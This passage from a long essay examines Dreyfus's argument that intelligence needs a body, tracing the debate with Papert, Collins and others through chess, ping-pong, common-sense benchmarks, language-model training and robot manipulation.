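Autor also described two ways around the obstacle. Engineers can simplify the surroundings so that a machine needs little flexibility, as they do in factories, or they can have a machine learn the unstated rules from examples. In 2014 he found the results of the second approach uneven. As that approach improved, his argument became much weaker for office work, where people leave plenty of examples in documents and messages, but it weakened less for cleaning.

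### Skills that leave a record

Even when people cannot put a skill into words, using it may leave traces from which a machine can learn it. Grammar, cycling and washing up are all tacit skills, but they differ greatly in the traces they leave.

English speakers will shorten "he is tall" to "he's tall", but they won't shorten "she is taller than he is" to "she is taller than he's", and few could say why. Yet each time they write such a sentence they leave an example of the rule, and a neural network can learn from billions of sentences. The record of this skill is also unusually complete, because what the skill produces is the sentence itself. Similarly, software trained on photographs now routinely recognizes faces, which was Polanyi's example of something people can do but cannot explain.

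Balancing a bicycle leaves a much poorer record, but engineers hardly need one. They know the physics, so they can program a controller directly or let a robot policy practise in simulation. In 2005 the Japanese electronics company Murata showed a small robot that rode a bicycle, using a spinning wheel in its body to keep its balance. It rode without anything like the human skill. Collins counts human knowledge of cycling as less tacit if a robot can ride by a formula. Thornton's main criticism is that what a robot does elsewhere cannot change how a person knows something. He is right, and likewise a cyclist's inability to explain balancing is no evidence that an engineer cannot build a machine that balances.

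No simple formula describes how a wet sponge drags across burnt fat when someone scrubs a pan, and the right pressure changes as the fat comes away. According to Physical Intelligence, people don't post instructions for moving the arm because everyone already knows how and because they couldn't convey it anyway. Videos show the movement but not the force, and a clean pan, unlike a sentence, shows almost nothing about how someone produced it.

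Physical Intelligence's robot learned to clean a greasy pan once the company had recorded examples. For comparison, the company gave the same kind of additional training to a standard model of images and text that had not first learned from a large collection of robot movements. Across the company's household challenges, that model completed none of the tasks and made average progress of 9%, against 72% for the company's own model. These figures cover the whole set of challenges, not just the pan, and come from the firm that built the better model, but the gap is very large. It suggests that text and pictures from the web contain little of the skill, and that recorded movements supply much of what is missing.

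Programmers cannot get a tacit skill by interviewing the people who have it, and a hand-written program for it will probably do badly unless someone discovers a formula. A machine may still be able to learn the skill from a record of people performing it, or by practising where it can tell whether it has succeeded. If no record exists, people can make one, although this can be expensive. People wrote billions of sentences for their own purposes, but robotics companies nearly always have to pay people to do tasks such as scrubbing a pan by remote control.

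## Dreyfus's argument that intelligence needs a body

Ryle and Polanyi wrote mainly about people, but Hubert Dreyfus turned similar observations into an argument about what computers could not do. His central idea was embodied know-how, meaning skill that exists in a body's trained responses to situations rather than in stored rules.

In a 1965 paper, Dreyfus mentioned the idea that intelligence needs a body only in a footnote, which credited it to the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty and said the paper would not defend it. Dreyfus (1972) made the idea central in *What Computers Can't Do*. He called pattern recognition a bodily skill on which all intelligent behaviour rests, and concluded that artificial intelligence is possible only if there can be an artificial agent with a body. He saw no reason in principle why someone could not build such an agent from parts sufficiently like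 those of a human being, but he doubted that anyone could do it with a programmed digital computer, even one with wheels and arms.

### Four assumptions

Dreyfus argued that AI researchers stayed so optimistic after a decade of disappointments because they held four assumptions. The biological assumption is that the brain processes information in separate steps, using something like on-off switches. The psychological assumption is that the mind works on pieces of information according to formal rules. The epistemological assumption is that all knowledge can be formalised as logical relations. The ontological assumption is that the world consists of independent facts, which a programmer could enter into a computer one at a time.

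Dreyfus treated the first as a question for brain science, and thought the evidence was against it. The mathematician John von Neumann had suggested in 1956 that nerves carry information partly in the rate of their pulses, which is a continuous quantity. But Dreyfus also pointed out that the answer mattered little, because even a brain made of switches might be a huge, randomly connected network of neurons. A computer could simulate such a network, but the program would look nothing like the ones Simon and Minsky were writing.

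The psychological and epistemological assumptions are easy to confuse, but a researcher can give up the first, that people follow rules, and still hope to find rules that reproduce what people do. In 1965 Dreyfus illustrated the difference with a chemical solution. Equations describe how the solution settles into equilibrium, and a computer can solve them step by step, but the chemicals don't do these calculations. Polanyi's cyclist likewise stays balanced without calculating the formula that describes balancing.

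Dreyfus rejected the ontological assumption, arguing that what counts as a fact depends on the situation. The same hazy layer on an apple looks like dust to someone who thinks the apple is wax, and like moisture to someone who thinks it is fresh.

### The argument in steps

Dreyfus spread his case over several books and papers and revised it as he went. Its core is roughly this:

1. Experts do not act by following rules.
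2. Computers can only follow rules.
3. Telling what is relevant in a situation requires a body with needs and a way of life shared with other people.
4. Both language and skilled action depend on telling what is relevant.
5. So computers, which have no such body or way of life, will fail at language as well as at skilled action.

### Whether experts follow rules

In the 1980s Dreyfus and his brother Stuart described five stages of learning a skill, with driving as one of their main examples.

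A novice driver follows rules that can be applied without experience, such as changing into second gear at ten miles an hour, regardless of hills or traffic. An advanced beginner has driven enough to use cues that nobody can define exactly, and changes gear when the engine sounds as if it is straining. At the third stage, a competent driver notices too many cues to deal with and has to choose which to attend to. Someone leaving a motorway on a curved exit decides to concentrate on speed, considers the road surface and the traffic, and worries about having chosen wrongly. A proficient driver who approaches a bend in the rain feels at once that the car is going too fast, but still has to decide whether to brake or just ease off the accelerator. An expert eases off by the right amount without having to decide.

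Dreyfus had already rejected, in 1972, the objection that the expert still follows the novice's rules, only faster and unconsciously. When control passes to the body, he wrote, the driver gains a flexibility that the original rules did not have, so the driver cannot simply be following the same rules unconsciously.

Dreyfus had better evidence from chess. Simon's group had recorded a player thinking aloud, who first noticed that an opposing rook was undefended and only then worked through possible moves. The group believed that a human player considers fewer than 100 positions before moving, which is too few to allow much checking of every piece in turn. Dreyfus argued that if a fast unconscious search had found the rook, it made little sense for the search to stop there and leave the player to find the best move by slow, conscious counting.

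Dreyfus also examined Newell and Simon's comparison of the General Problem Solver with a person working on the same logic problem. The person applied two forms of a rule at once, while the program applied them one after the other. The person also went back to correct an earlier step, which the program could not do. Newell and Simon reported five such exceptions but said that, apart from these, the program completely explained the person's behaviour. Dreyfus replied that this was like announcing a law of falling bodies that held for all but five objects.

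The main reply to this part of his case came from Papert, Minsky's partner on the block-stacking robot. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert (1968) objected that people cannot discover how their brains work by noticing how thinking feels. For example, a clear blue sky looks continuous, although the retina is a mosaic of separate cells. The objection is strong against the five stages, which describe what learning is like for the learner, but weaker against the chess and logic examples, which compare behaviour. The evidence makes it unlikely that experts run through the rules in a driving manual or a chess primer, but it reveals little about what computation their brains may be doing instead.

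### Whether computers can only follow rules

Every digital computer carries out instructions, even when it runs a neural network, so the second premise is always true in one sense. But Dreyfus needed the stronger claim that the instructions must be about the task. A symbolic program's instructions are about the task, so the program lacks any rule that nobody can state. The instructions that run a neural network only multiply and add numbers, and they can be the same for driving as for translation. What the network has learned about driving is in its connections. The premise therefore holds for symbolic AI, but for trained networks it is true only in a sense that doesn't support the conclusion.

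Dreyfus came close to making this point himself. In 1965 he accepted that a digital computer could in principle simulate the brain's physical processes, in which case it would follow rules about chemistry rather than chess. He set the possibility aside because nobody knew the equations, and solving them even for the simplest reaction would take far too long. This objection was only practical, but his argument was about what was possible in principle. Neural networks later did follow rules that weren't about the task, and nobody had to find the brain's equations to build them, because they only loosely resemble a brain and get their abilities from training.

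In 1972 Dreyfus also considered the possibility of giving a computer a few built-in reflexes, like a baby's response to a smile, and letting it learn the rest. He wrote that this "might be a way out" of the problem of recognising contexts, but that no AI work at the time was attempting it. He doubted that it would succeed, since he could not see how a child gets from fixed reflexes to flexible understanding.

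By 1988 neural networks were popular again, and Dreyfus and Dreyfus treated them as a serious rival to symbolic AI. They accepted that a network might behave intelligently without containing any theory of what it was dealing with, but they questioned how it would generalise. A network that has learned from examples must treat each new case as similar to some of the old ones, and two things can be similar in endless ways. The brothers suspected that a network would generalise from the same similarities as people do only if it shared human needs and had a humanlike body.

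There is a mathematical result behind this worry, which Dreyfus had cited in 1972 from Satosi Watanabe, a scientist working on pattern recognition. Take three objects: a swan, a duck and a hammer. If any grouping of them counts as a property, the swan and the duck share exactly two properties, being in the group "swan and duck" and being in the group of all three. The duck and the hammer also share two, "duck and hammer" and all three. In general, any two of n objects share

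2ⁿ⁻² properties.

If every possible grouping of ten objects counts as a property, any two of the objects share 256 properties. By this count, a duck is as similar to a hammer as it is to a swan. It is more similar to the swan only if some properties count for more than others. The result proves that any learner must prefer some groupings to others, but not that this preference has to come from a body. A neural network gets some of it from its design and some from training examples that people have chosen or written.

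Dreyfus was more pessimistic in his new introduction to the 1992 edition, *What Computers Still Can't Do*. He considered symbolic AI finished and thought that neural networks deserved a chance but would probably fail too. Around the same time, he and his brother told a possibly apocryphal story about an army network that had learned to pick out photographs of forests with tanks in them but failed on new pictures. The photographs with tanks had been taken in different weather from those without, and the network had learned to recognise the weather.

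Dreyfus's last major statement on the subject, *Why Heideggerian AI Failed* (2007), discusses researchers who had tried to take his side by building systems inspired by Martin Heidegger, the German philosopher he drew on most. He thought they had not gone far enough, and that success would take a detailed model of a body very like a human one, including its needs, pains and cultural background. By then he no longer relied on the claim that computers follow rules, and his argument rested almost entirely on the third premise.

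### The problem of relevance

Dreyfus's best example of the relevance problem is betting on horses. A bettor normally looks at the horse's age, its past results, its jockey and the competition. In 1965 Dreyfus pointed out that something else may decide the race, such as the horse being allergic to goldenrod or the jockey having just quarrelled with the owner. In 1972 he added a version by the philosopher Charles Taylor, in which the jockey's mother died the day before.

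Suppose a program stores the fact that people often do less than their best after a close relative dies. Nobody will have filed this fact under horse racing, because it could bear on almost anything people do. If the program instead retrieves everything it knows about jockeys, men and horses, it will also retrieve facts about centaurs. If it tests every stored fact for its effect on a race, it won't finish before the race ends.

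As a modest hypothetical example, a program with a million facts would have about 500 billion pairs to check. At a million pairs a second, this would take almost six days. With ten million facts, it would take about nineteen months. Checking pairs would not be enough in the jockey's case, because the program has to connect the death, the general fact about grief and the race.

Telling the program what sort of situation it is in would let it ignore most of its stored facts. A knife means one thing at dinner, another in an operating theatre and another in a fight. But the program has to identify the situation from its features, and which features matter depends on a wider situation, which it also has to identify. Dreyfus argued that this regress has no end for a machine that starts from isolated facts. People don't face it because they are always in some situation already and carry their sense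 of what matters from one moment to the next. The bettor wants to win and knows what struggle and grief are like, so the news about the jockey's mother stands out.

Dreyfus argued that a list of goals programmed into the machine could not stand in for wants, because human needs are not definite enough to list. A man who falls in love comes to need a particular woman, but he did not need her in particular before they met. His need became specific only when he found what satisfied it, and the change affected what else mattered to him.

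Papert made two good objections. First, people also overlook facts that turn out to be decisive, so Dreyfus was comparing computers with an imaginary, infallible bettor. Second, Dreyfus wrote as if a computer could find an item in a long list only by going through the whole list, when programmers already knew much quicker methods.

Neither objection removes the difficulty. Bettors may make mistakes, but they see in a second why the obituary matters, and the symbolic programs of the time had no comparable ability. Even Minsky had written that methods which worked neatly on small models would not work efficiently on large ones. Dreyfus saw a real problem earlier and more clearly than most of the people trying to build the programs.

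He was less successful in showing that only a body could solve it. People's sense of what matters probably does grow out of their needs, but it doesn't follow that a machine must acquire it the same way. His own example suggests that it needn't. Taylor says that a bettor who has ridden horses can sense more finely what may go wrong, but that even a "city-bred gangster" has some idea of what it is to strain to win. Riding experience therefore helps but isn't necessary. The bettor also learns of the death by reading about it in a newspaper. People with bodies and needs have written a great deal about jockeys, grief and losing, and have thereby selected much of what is relevant. A network trained on their writing can learn from that selection, which is a large part of why his predictions about language failed.

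### MacHack and the argument over chess

Chess was the first test of Dreyfus's view. In 1965 he wrote that no chess program could play "even amateur chess". He thought computers could master checkers but would soon run into difficulty with chess, because a chess player needs a sense of the whole board to know where to look.

In 1967 Papert arranged for Dreyfus to play MacHack, a chess program by Richard Greenblatt at MIT, and MacHack won easily. The SIGART newsletter printed the game with Dreyfus's remark about amateur chess as its only comment. Dreyfus protested that he had been stating a fact about the programs of 1965, not making a prediction. The remark supports him when read alone, but the same paper also said that the boundary of what computers could do was near. Papert asked what that could mean if a program had just gone past it. Dreyfus's method of finding the boundary was unreliable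 if MacHack was a significant advance. If it was not, the boundary lay beyond what most people can do, since MacHack played creditable tournament chess.

Papert also thought that the difference between checkers and chess was one of degree. He took 7 as a plausible average number of legal moves in a checkers position and 30 in a chess position. Looking six moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately, then gives

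7⁶ = 117,649 sequences in checkers and 30⁶ = 729,000,000 in chess.

A computer of the 1960s was too slow to examine all 729 million possibilities, so programs like MacHack examined only the moves that looked plausible. Thirty years later Deep Blue, at 200 million positions a second, could have gone through them all in under four seconds. On chess, Papert had been right to complain that Dreyfus drew conclusions about every possible digital computer from the "puny machines" of the first decade.

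In 1972 Dreyfus acknowledged the defeat, calling himself "a rank amateur". He added that MacHack had lost every tournament game in the past two years, and that this was what one should expect from a digital computer. Relations between the two sides were poor by then. Dreyfus quoted the transcript of a RAND meeting where a computer scientist defended one of Dreyfus's conclusions and Papert replied, "I protest vehemently against crediting Dreyfus with any good." An outside reviewer for The New York Review of Books was more balanced, agreeing that small early successes had made AI researchers overconfident but questioning how much this proved.

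### Whether a computer could play ping-pong

Dreyfus's argument about movement was more concrete than his argument about language. Two places can be close together in space but far apart for someone reaching for them, because scratching the back takes quite a different movement from scratching the ear. People learn these differences by living in their bodies. A programmer had to calculate a robot arm's path, and each added joint made this harder. Dreyfus repeated a rumour that an elaborate arm Minsky had built by 1965 had still never been programmed to move. To play ping-pong, the computer would also have to finish its calculations before the ball arrived, and Dreyfus thought the outlook "not very promising".

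Papert found it absurd that a philosophy journal, the *Review of Metaphysics*, had published this argument. He wrote that whether a particular arm could intercept a ball was a routine engineering question, and that Heidegger and Merleau-Ponty had nothing to contribute to it.

A rough calculation partly supports both of them. A ball travelling at 10 metres a second crosses a 2.74-metre table in about 0.27 seconds. A computer running a million instructions a second could carry out about 270,000 instructions in that time. By Moravec's estimate, matching a human retina for that long would take 270 million. Following a single ball takes far less computation than full human vision, but Dreyfus had reason to doubt the machines of his day. The difficulty was speed, though, and it eased as computers became faster.

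Robots now play table tennis well. In 2024 Google DeepMind reported that its robot arm won 13 of 29 matches against people. It beat all the beginners and about half of the intermediate players, and lost to all the advanced ones. In 2026 Sony's robot Ace beat several elite players under official rules, although it lost to professionals. Digital computers control both robots, and neither has anything like human needs or a human way of life.

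That settles the dispute over ping-pong in Papert's favour, but it is weaker evidence about manual skill in general. Ping-pong has advantages for a robot that scrubbing a pan does not. Engineers know the physics, as they do for balancing a bicycle, so a robot can practise in simulation. The bat touches the ball for about a thousandth of a second, and the robot doesn't have to hold or work on anything that bends, slips or sticks.

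### What he predicted

Dreyfus limited his predictions to digital computers that start with adult knowledge written in by programmers. He was most definite about language and everyday reasoning, for which his 1972 classification of intelligent activities lists the possible kinds of program as "None". He was more tentative about arms and hands, mostly reporting that nobody yet knew how to program them. The table groups perception with movement because Dreyfus regarded perception as a bodily skill.

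| Task | What Dreyfus expected of programmed computers |
|---|---|
| **Language and reasoning** | |
| Translating ordinary language | No program could do it as people do |
| Working out what an ambiguous sentence means | No program could do it as people do |
| Solving open-ended everyday problems | No program could do it as people do |
| Proving theorems that have no mechanical method | Rules of thumb would help up to a point, then fail |
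| Playing chess at the highest level | Rules of thumb would help up to a point, then fail |
| **Perception and bodily skill** | |
| Recognising varied and distorted patterns | No program could do it as people do |
| Typing out speech from any speaker | Further progress unlikely |
| Moving an arm with many joints and using tools | Unsolved, and harder with every joint |
| Playing ping-pong | Outlook not very promising |

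## Why the predictions about language and reasoning failed

Taken literally, Dreyfus's predictions about language and everyday reasoning came true. They covered only computers that programmers had filled with facts and rules, and no such program ever learned to converse freely. But his argument about relevance also implies that no machine would use language flexibly or show common sense without a body that has needs and a life among other people, and this broader prediction failed.

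Common sense involves both knowing ordinary facts and seeing which ones matter. *Can Machines Have Common Sense?*, a 2021 review in The New Atlantis of a book by Erik Larson, listed things that anyone knows about a coffee mug, such as that it will break if it falls from a window but not onto a carpet, and that it played no part in the French Revolution. The reviewer had never thought of most of these facts before. If a draught blows through the room, the only fact that matters is that the mug can hold down papers. The reviewer agreed with Larson that neural networks had made little progress on this.

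People who wanted to build thinking machines had similar expectations. Brooks points out that in 1948 the computing pioneer Alan Turing said a sure way to make an intelligent machine would be to replace a person part by part with machinery and let the result roam the countryside. Turing judged this too difficult for the time and considered what a machine without a body could do instead. He thought it might manage games or mathematics, but that learning languages probably depended too much on senses and movement.

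### The object on the table

In 2022 Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and then chief AI scientist at Meta, made a version of the claim that anyone could check. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he gave the example of pushing a table with an object on it. Everybody knows that the object will move too, but LeCun believed that no text in the world explained this, so a model trained purely on text, even a "GPT 5000", was "never going to learn about this".

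Unlike Dreyfus, LeCun thought a machine could learn common sense without a body, largely by watching video. But he also thought text contained too little information to teach it. If he was right about text, a language model still could not have common sense.

Chatbots were answering his question correctly by 2023. LeCun was probably wrong about the text as well. School physics exercises ask when a crate on the back of a lorry will start to slip, and the answer is when the lorry's acceleration exceeds

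μg,

where μ measures the friction between the crate and the lorry and g is the acceleration due to gravity. With μ = 0.4, that is about 3.9 metres per second squared. Below that the crate moves with the lorry, just as LeCun's object moves with the table.

A single question is weak evidence, especially since the interview transcript is itself a text that contains the answer. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander ran a better test for *My Bet*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He gave a newer version of the model GPT-3 questions that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had used to expose earlier models' mistakes. He also asked a similar question each time, in case OpenAI had added Marcus's examples to the training data. Of six prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed, the newer version got four clearly right, according to the tally Marcus quotes in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* One prompt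 asked where someone's clothes were if they had left them at the dry cleaner's yesterday and not yet picked them up.

*PIQA* (Bisk, Zellers and colleagues, 2019), an earlier and larger test, examined whether AI could learn to answer questions about everyday physical matters without experiencing the physical world, which is almost exactly what Dreyfus would have wanted to know. Each question gives a goal and two possible ways to reach it. For example, if the goal is to separate an egg yolk from the white with a plastic bottle, one solution is to squeeze the bottle, press it against the yolk and release it, and the other is to press it against the yolk and keep pushing. The researchers took ideas from a website of do-it-yourself instructions and had people write a correct solution and a subtly wrong one. In about 60% of the questions, the two differed by only one or two words.

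People chose correctly 95% of the time. The best model, RoBERTa, scored 77%, compared with 50% for guessing. Bisk and colleagues blamed the gap on reporting bias, the tendency of writers to leave out what everybody knows. Hardly anyone writes that a toothpick is a bad tool for applying eyeshadow. Even so, they thought it reasonable to expect that models trained on large amounts of web text might eventually do better than people.

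Six years later, more than 350 researchers from over 65 countries wrote a new test of this kind in over 100 languages. *Global PIQA* (2025) reports that the leading models did well overall but worse in languages with less text available. On questions the researchers translated to make languages comparable, the gap in accuracy between languages reached 68%. A shortage of text can explain this gap, but lacking a body cannot, because a model lacks a body in every language. Some of the errors, though, presumably come from misreading the language rather than not knowing the physical fact.

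### How text carries facts that nobody wrote down

Facts that people don't state still affect what they write, so a language model has something to learn from despite reporting bias. If someone carries a suitcase upstairs, the suitcase is probably lighter than the person, and if someone walks into a shed, the shed is probably bigger. *Verb Physics* (2017) describes an early attempt to use such clues. Its method inferred two things together: how pairs of objects compare in properties such as size and weight, and what each verb implies about the objects involved. Progress on either helps with the other. Once a program has worked out that people are usually heavier than what they carry, it can use each new sentence about carrying to infer something about another object.

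A language model picks up regularities like these without anyone setting the puzzles. Suppose its training text includes this passage:

*In the hall, Ana put her cup on a trolley. She pushed the trolley into the kitchen, answered the phone in the study, and went to fetch her cup from the kitchen.*

The passage never mentions that the cup moved. During training, the model receives everything up to "from the" and gives each word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program then compares this with the word that does come next. The penalty is

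−ln(probability the model gave to the actual next word),

which is zero if the model was certain of the right word and grows as the probability shrinks. The program adjusts the network's connections slightly to make the penalty smaller, and repeats this for the next word, and then for billions of other passages.

The table shows three ways a model might predict the last word. The probabilities are invented, and in each case the remaining 5% is spread over other words.

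| | Goes by the last room mentioned | Goes by where Ana put the cup | Moves the cup with the trolley |
|---|---|---|---|
| "hall" | 5% | 85% | 5% |
| "study" | 85% | 5% | 5% |
| "kitchen" | 5% | 5% | 85% |
| **Penalty** | **3.0** | **3.0** | **0.16** |

The first two methods often work on simpler passages, so a model may well learn them first. They fail here, so the penalty pushes the connections towards a method that gives "kitchen" a higher probability.

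One passage would teach the model almost nothing general, and the model could memorise the answer. But people also write about waiters who carry trays across a room and then hand out the drinks, parcels that arrive with the van, and someone who knocks a table and spills the coffee. The model could learn a separate rule for each kind of support, but a single regularity, that things resting on something usually move with it, improves its predictions on all of these passages and on others it has not yet seen. A model that has far more text to predict than it can memorise will tend to learn the regularity.

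LeCun had described much of this himself, about 45 minutes before his remark about the table. He explained that only a few words make sense in the sentence "the cat is chasing the blank in the kitchen" because there is an "underlying reality" behind it. He used the example to show how a model can represent its uncertainty with a long list of probabilities, but it also shows why text contains more information about the world than its writers deliberately put there.

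A model may fail to learn a particular regularity if a simpler habit works nearly as well on the training text. The difference appears only on questions written to expose it, as in the test by Bisk and colleagues. *Do Neural Language Representations Learn Physical Commonsense?* (2019) assumes that, given enough text, a model could learn a great deal about objects, their properties and what people can do with them. This was still unproven in 2019. Reporting bias made learning from text slower and less reliable, but not impossible, and developers compensated for much of its effect with more text and larger networks.

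The same process gives a model something like a sense of relevance. Writers who mention the death of a jockey's mother, to use Dreyfus's example, usually do so because the death affects what happens next, so a model that ignored it would predict the following sentences badly.

### From predicting text to solving problems

A model that only predicts text will tend to reason about as well as the people who wrote it, and will reproduce many of their mistakes. Developers got beyond this by training models further on problems whose answers a computer can check. As LeCun and Manyika (2026), in *Learning Abstractions*, discuss, most answers need a person to rate them, but a computer can run a program or check a mathematical proof. The method works roughly like this:

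1. The model writes many attempts at the same problem, each with its reasoning.
2. A checking program marks each attempt right or wrong.
3. The training program adjusts the connections to make the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely.
4. The process repeats with other problems, which can become harder as the model improves.

If checking a result or starting again tends to lead to right answers, the model does these things more often, so nobody has to tell it which kinds of reasoning to use.

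Training on text has to come first, because the model learns little from a problem that it never solves. Suppose it solves a problem on one attempt in eight. The chance that at least one of 16 independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (7/8)¹⁶ = 0.88,

so there will usually be a success to reinforce. A model that began with random connections might succeed once in a million attempts or less. Its chance of a success in 16 attempts would be about 0.000016, and the training would have nothing to work with. The text that people wrote makes the model good enough to succeed sometimes, and practice then makes it better than the text.

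Practice of this kind helps explain how, by 2026, AI systems had solved long-standing open problems in mathematics without a human solution to copy.

Physics is a useful case because it concerns the world that the models have never touched. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) describes how experts checked six benchmarks and found mistakes in all of them. In many cases the model's solution was right and the official answer was wrong. Once the experts had removed or repaired the faulty questions, the model GPT-5.6-Sol scored above 90% on every benchmark, if one correct answer in four attempts counts as a success. That is a generous way of counting. A model that had a 44% chance on every attempt at every question would also reach 90%, since

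1 − 0.56⁴ = 0.90.

In practice a model tends to get the same questions right each time, so its average is likely to be much higher than 44%. The researchers concluded that the field needs new and harder questions. Their result covers only well-posed problems with definite answers, and physics research requires much more than solving those.

Models did worse when they had to get the physics from a picture. *PhysicsMind* (2026) reports accuracy from 25%, about what guessing would give, to 85% on questions about simple scenes involving balance, levers and Newton's first law. GPT-5 had the best scores on balance and levers, at 70%. These models were from 2025, so their age may explain part of the difference from the later result. But the difference also fits the mechanism described above. Textbooks and worked solutions show how to calculate with a lever, but people rarely need to write down how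 a particular lever looks when it is about to tip.

The models had advanced further in software than in any other paid work done entirely at a computer, and METR's software tasks had become too easy for the strongest models. The models were less reliable at long office tasks, but none of this work requires a body, and better vision and more practice could fix many of the failures.

Brooks, who had expected language to need grounding in experience, writes that the change was "head spinning for most researchers, including me". He still thinks the models tend to make things up. LeCun had long favoured training networks by prediction, but expected it to succeed first with video. He told Manyika he was surprised that such a simple form of it worked so well for text. His explanation is that a model can give a probability to every word in a finite vocabulary, but nobody knows how to do the same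 for every possible next frame of a video.

### Madeleine

Long before language models, philosophers and AI researchers argued over the case of Madeleine, whose life seemed to show that language could develop without bodily skill. The neurologist Oliver Sacks described her as a woman of about sixty who had been blind from birth and had cerebral palsy. She had never used her hands, not even to read Braille. Other people had read to her all her life, and Sacks found her highly intelligent, well informed and articulate.

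Douglas Lenat, who led a long project to type common sense into a computer as explicit facts, cited Madeleine as evidence that intelligence doesn't depend on having a working body. Dreyfus replied in 1992 that she did have a body, with an inside and an outside, which other people could move around, and that she had physical and emotional feelings. He argued that this let her share to some extent in other people's experience of the world, and so understand what they read to her.

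Collins (1996) took up the case in *Embedded or embodied?*, his review of Dreyfus's book. He thought that Madeleine had learned to talk as other people do because she was embedded in a society that talked with her. Dreyfus had emphasized walking, reaching and handling tools, but if the body she needed was as limited as he now allowed, these could not be essential to learning a language. Collins still thought that a community's language reflects the bodies its members typically have, and that people speak of chairs as they do because most of them bend at the knee. But an individual with a very different body can learn that language from the others.

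Collins had the stronger argument. Dreyfus defended the claim that language needs a body by reducing what counts as a body to something almost any person must have. But Madeleine's case could not settle whether a learner needs a body at all, because she could hear, speak, and feel hunger and pain, and she had a human brain.

Language models supply the missing case, since they have no body, even in the reduced sense, and can still discuss chairs well. They also fit Collins's view that the community matters more than the individual's body, because people with ordinary bodies wrote nearly all of the text they learn from. However, they are not embedded in a society as Madeleine was. They learn from far more words than anyone could hear in a lifetime, and they may need so many because they lack what she had. So they show that a machine can learn to use language without a body, but not that Madeleine's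 body contributed nothing to how she learned.

People making this argument less often mention the end of Sacks's account. Madeleine's hands had normal sensation, but at first she could not recognise even simple objects by touch. One day the nurses left her food slightly out of reach, and she grabbed a bagel. She then explored objects and faces with her hands, and within a year she was making sculptures. She had learned a great deal about the world from decades of listening to books, but she learned to use her hands only through practice.

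### Performance and understanding

Dreyfus still has defenders, but few of them now deny that language models perform well. In *What Can Computers Do Now?* (2024), Schuering and Schmid review his claims and conclude that AI systems are close to showing all the abilities he said they would lack, but do so "in an almost imposter-type way", because they predict what to do without knowing what they are doing. They admit that some psychologists suspect people of something similar when they apply moral rules they have learned. Because their argument is about what lies behind the performance, better performance cannot refute it, and the argument gives no guidance about what machines will be able to do next.

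Martin and Williams (2025), in *What ChatGPT still can't do (but we might do with it)*, are more critical of Dreyfus. They point out that Deep Blue beat Kasparov using both calculation and a store of 700,000 grandmaster games. When it recognised a position, it took account of what strong players had done there and how the game had ended. Dreyfus had considered whether a computer could play chess by searching every possibility, by finding a mathematical shortcut, or by following rules of thumb that experts could state. He had not considered that it might use a record of what experts did, without their having to explain it. Martin and Williams see ChatGPT as applying the same idea on a much larger scale, and conclude that Dreyfus would have had to revisit his critique.

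They prefer to think of ChatGPT as one part of a partnership in which people write the training text and the prompts. This is a fair reminder of where the skill came from. The limit they had tested themselves was in logic. They regularly asked ChatGPT to construct formal proofs and found that deduction was not its strongest skill. The mathematical results of 2026 show that this limit did not last. It was also an odd limit to offer on Dreyfus's behalf, since he thought formal logic was what computers would do best.

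A more serious objection is that a model's words have no connection to the things they are about. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named this the symbol grounding problem in 1990. Someone who knows no Chinese and has only a Chinese-Chinese dictionary can look up word after word without learning what any of them means. Harnad thinks a system has to connect at least some of its words to the world through its own senses and actions, and build the rest on those. In *Can ChatGPT Be Grounded Top-Down?*, an exchange on his blog, a colleague suggests that Harnad may be arguing from a lack of imagination, and that a chatbot might learn language first and then use a robot's sensors to connect the essential words to things. Harnad rejects this, but if the colleague is right, a system could learn language before its words are grounded, even if real understanding requires grounding.

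Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, accept that words need grounding but deny that this takes a body. (This is Shrikanth Narayanan of the University of Southern California, not the Princeton computer scientist who criticised Moravec's paradox.) They define embodiment as being present in physical space, and grounding as a consistent link between symbols and something outside them. They then treat intelligence as a combination of four abilities and ask what each requires:

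- **Prediction** needs neither grounding nor a body, since language models predict text very well from its statistics.
- **Motivation** needs grounding, because nothing in a set of symbols makes one state of affairs better than another.
- **Understanding causes** needs interaction, because an agent has to act and see what changes.
- **Learning from experience** needs feedback from outside, so that the agent can tell better results from worse ones.

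An agent can get the last three in a digital environment. When it writes a program, runs it and receives an error message, it has evidence from outside its own words that it was wrong. Ma and Narayanan imagine a language model that has to earn money on the internet by selling small pieces of software. It compares what each kind of work brings in and changes its plans to match. A person helps with bank transfers and identity checks but contributes no ideas.

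The argument is purely theoretical, and much of it depends on how it defines intelligence. If intelligence consists of those four abilities, it clearly doesn't need arms and legs. Dreyfus would have replied that the list leaves out what he was talking about, and that people's motives come from needs that nobody can specify in advance. Ma and Narayanan concede that physical intuition may require a body, and answer only that intelligence doesn't require physical intuition. Usefully, they separate having a body from having contact with something that can prove you wrong, which Dreyfus and Brooks had usually treated as the same thing. Training on problems with checkable answers provides that contact without a body, and it did the most to improve the models' reasoning.

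A machine with no body, no needs and no life among people can use language flexibly, answer most common-sense questions and prove new theorems. This refutes the claim that a body is necessary to perform these tasks. People with bodies wrote the training text, but the original claim was about what the learner needs.

The evidence doesn't settle whether the models understand what they write. If understanding means feeling what grief is like, or caring whether the horse wins, then good answers are weak evidence of it, and Dreyfus may still be right that it takes a living body. If it means being able to use a fact correctly in new situations, then the models understand a good deal, and further tests can show how much. LeCun's current criticism concerns this second kind of understanding. He told Manyika that a model that seems very clever can suddenly fail on a basic notion because its training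 did not cover one version of the question, and that AI systems still don't come close to animals in understanding the physical world. He also said he had no doubt machines would one day be as intelligent as people in every domain.

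## Why handling objects stayed hard

Language models learned from text that people had already written, then improved by practising on problems whose answers a computer could check. Robots that handle objects started with almost no recorded movement to learn from, and their practice is slow and breaks things. Some roboticists think this shortage of data explains most of the delay. Others put more weight on the sense of touch, the physics of contact, errors that build up over a long task, or weak and fragile hands. These explanations could all be true at once, but they have different implications for how long the difficulty should last.

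### The 100,000-year data gap

A language model can train on any ordinary sentence, because the next word serves as the right answer. A robot policy needs recordings that pair the robot's camera images with the joint movements that followed. Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*, explains that the policy learns to predict the next movement, often as a set of joint angles. Hardly anyone had a reason to make such recordings before people started to train robots this way.

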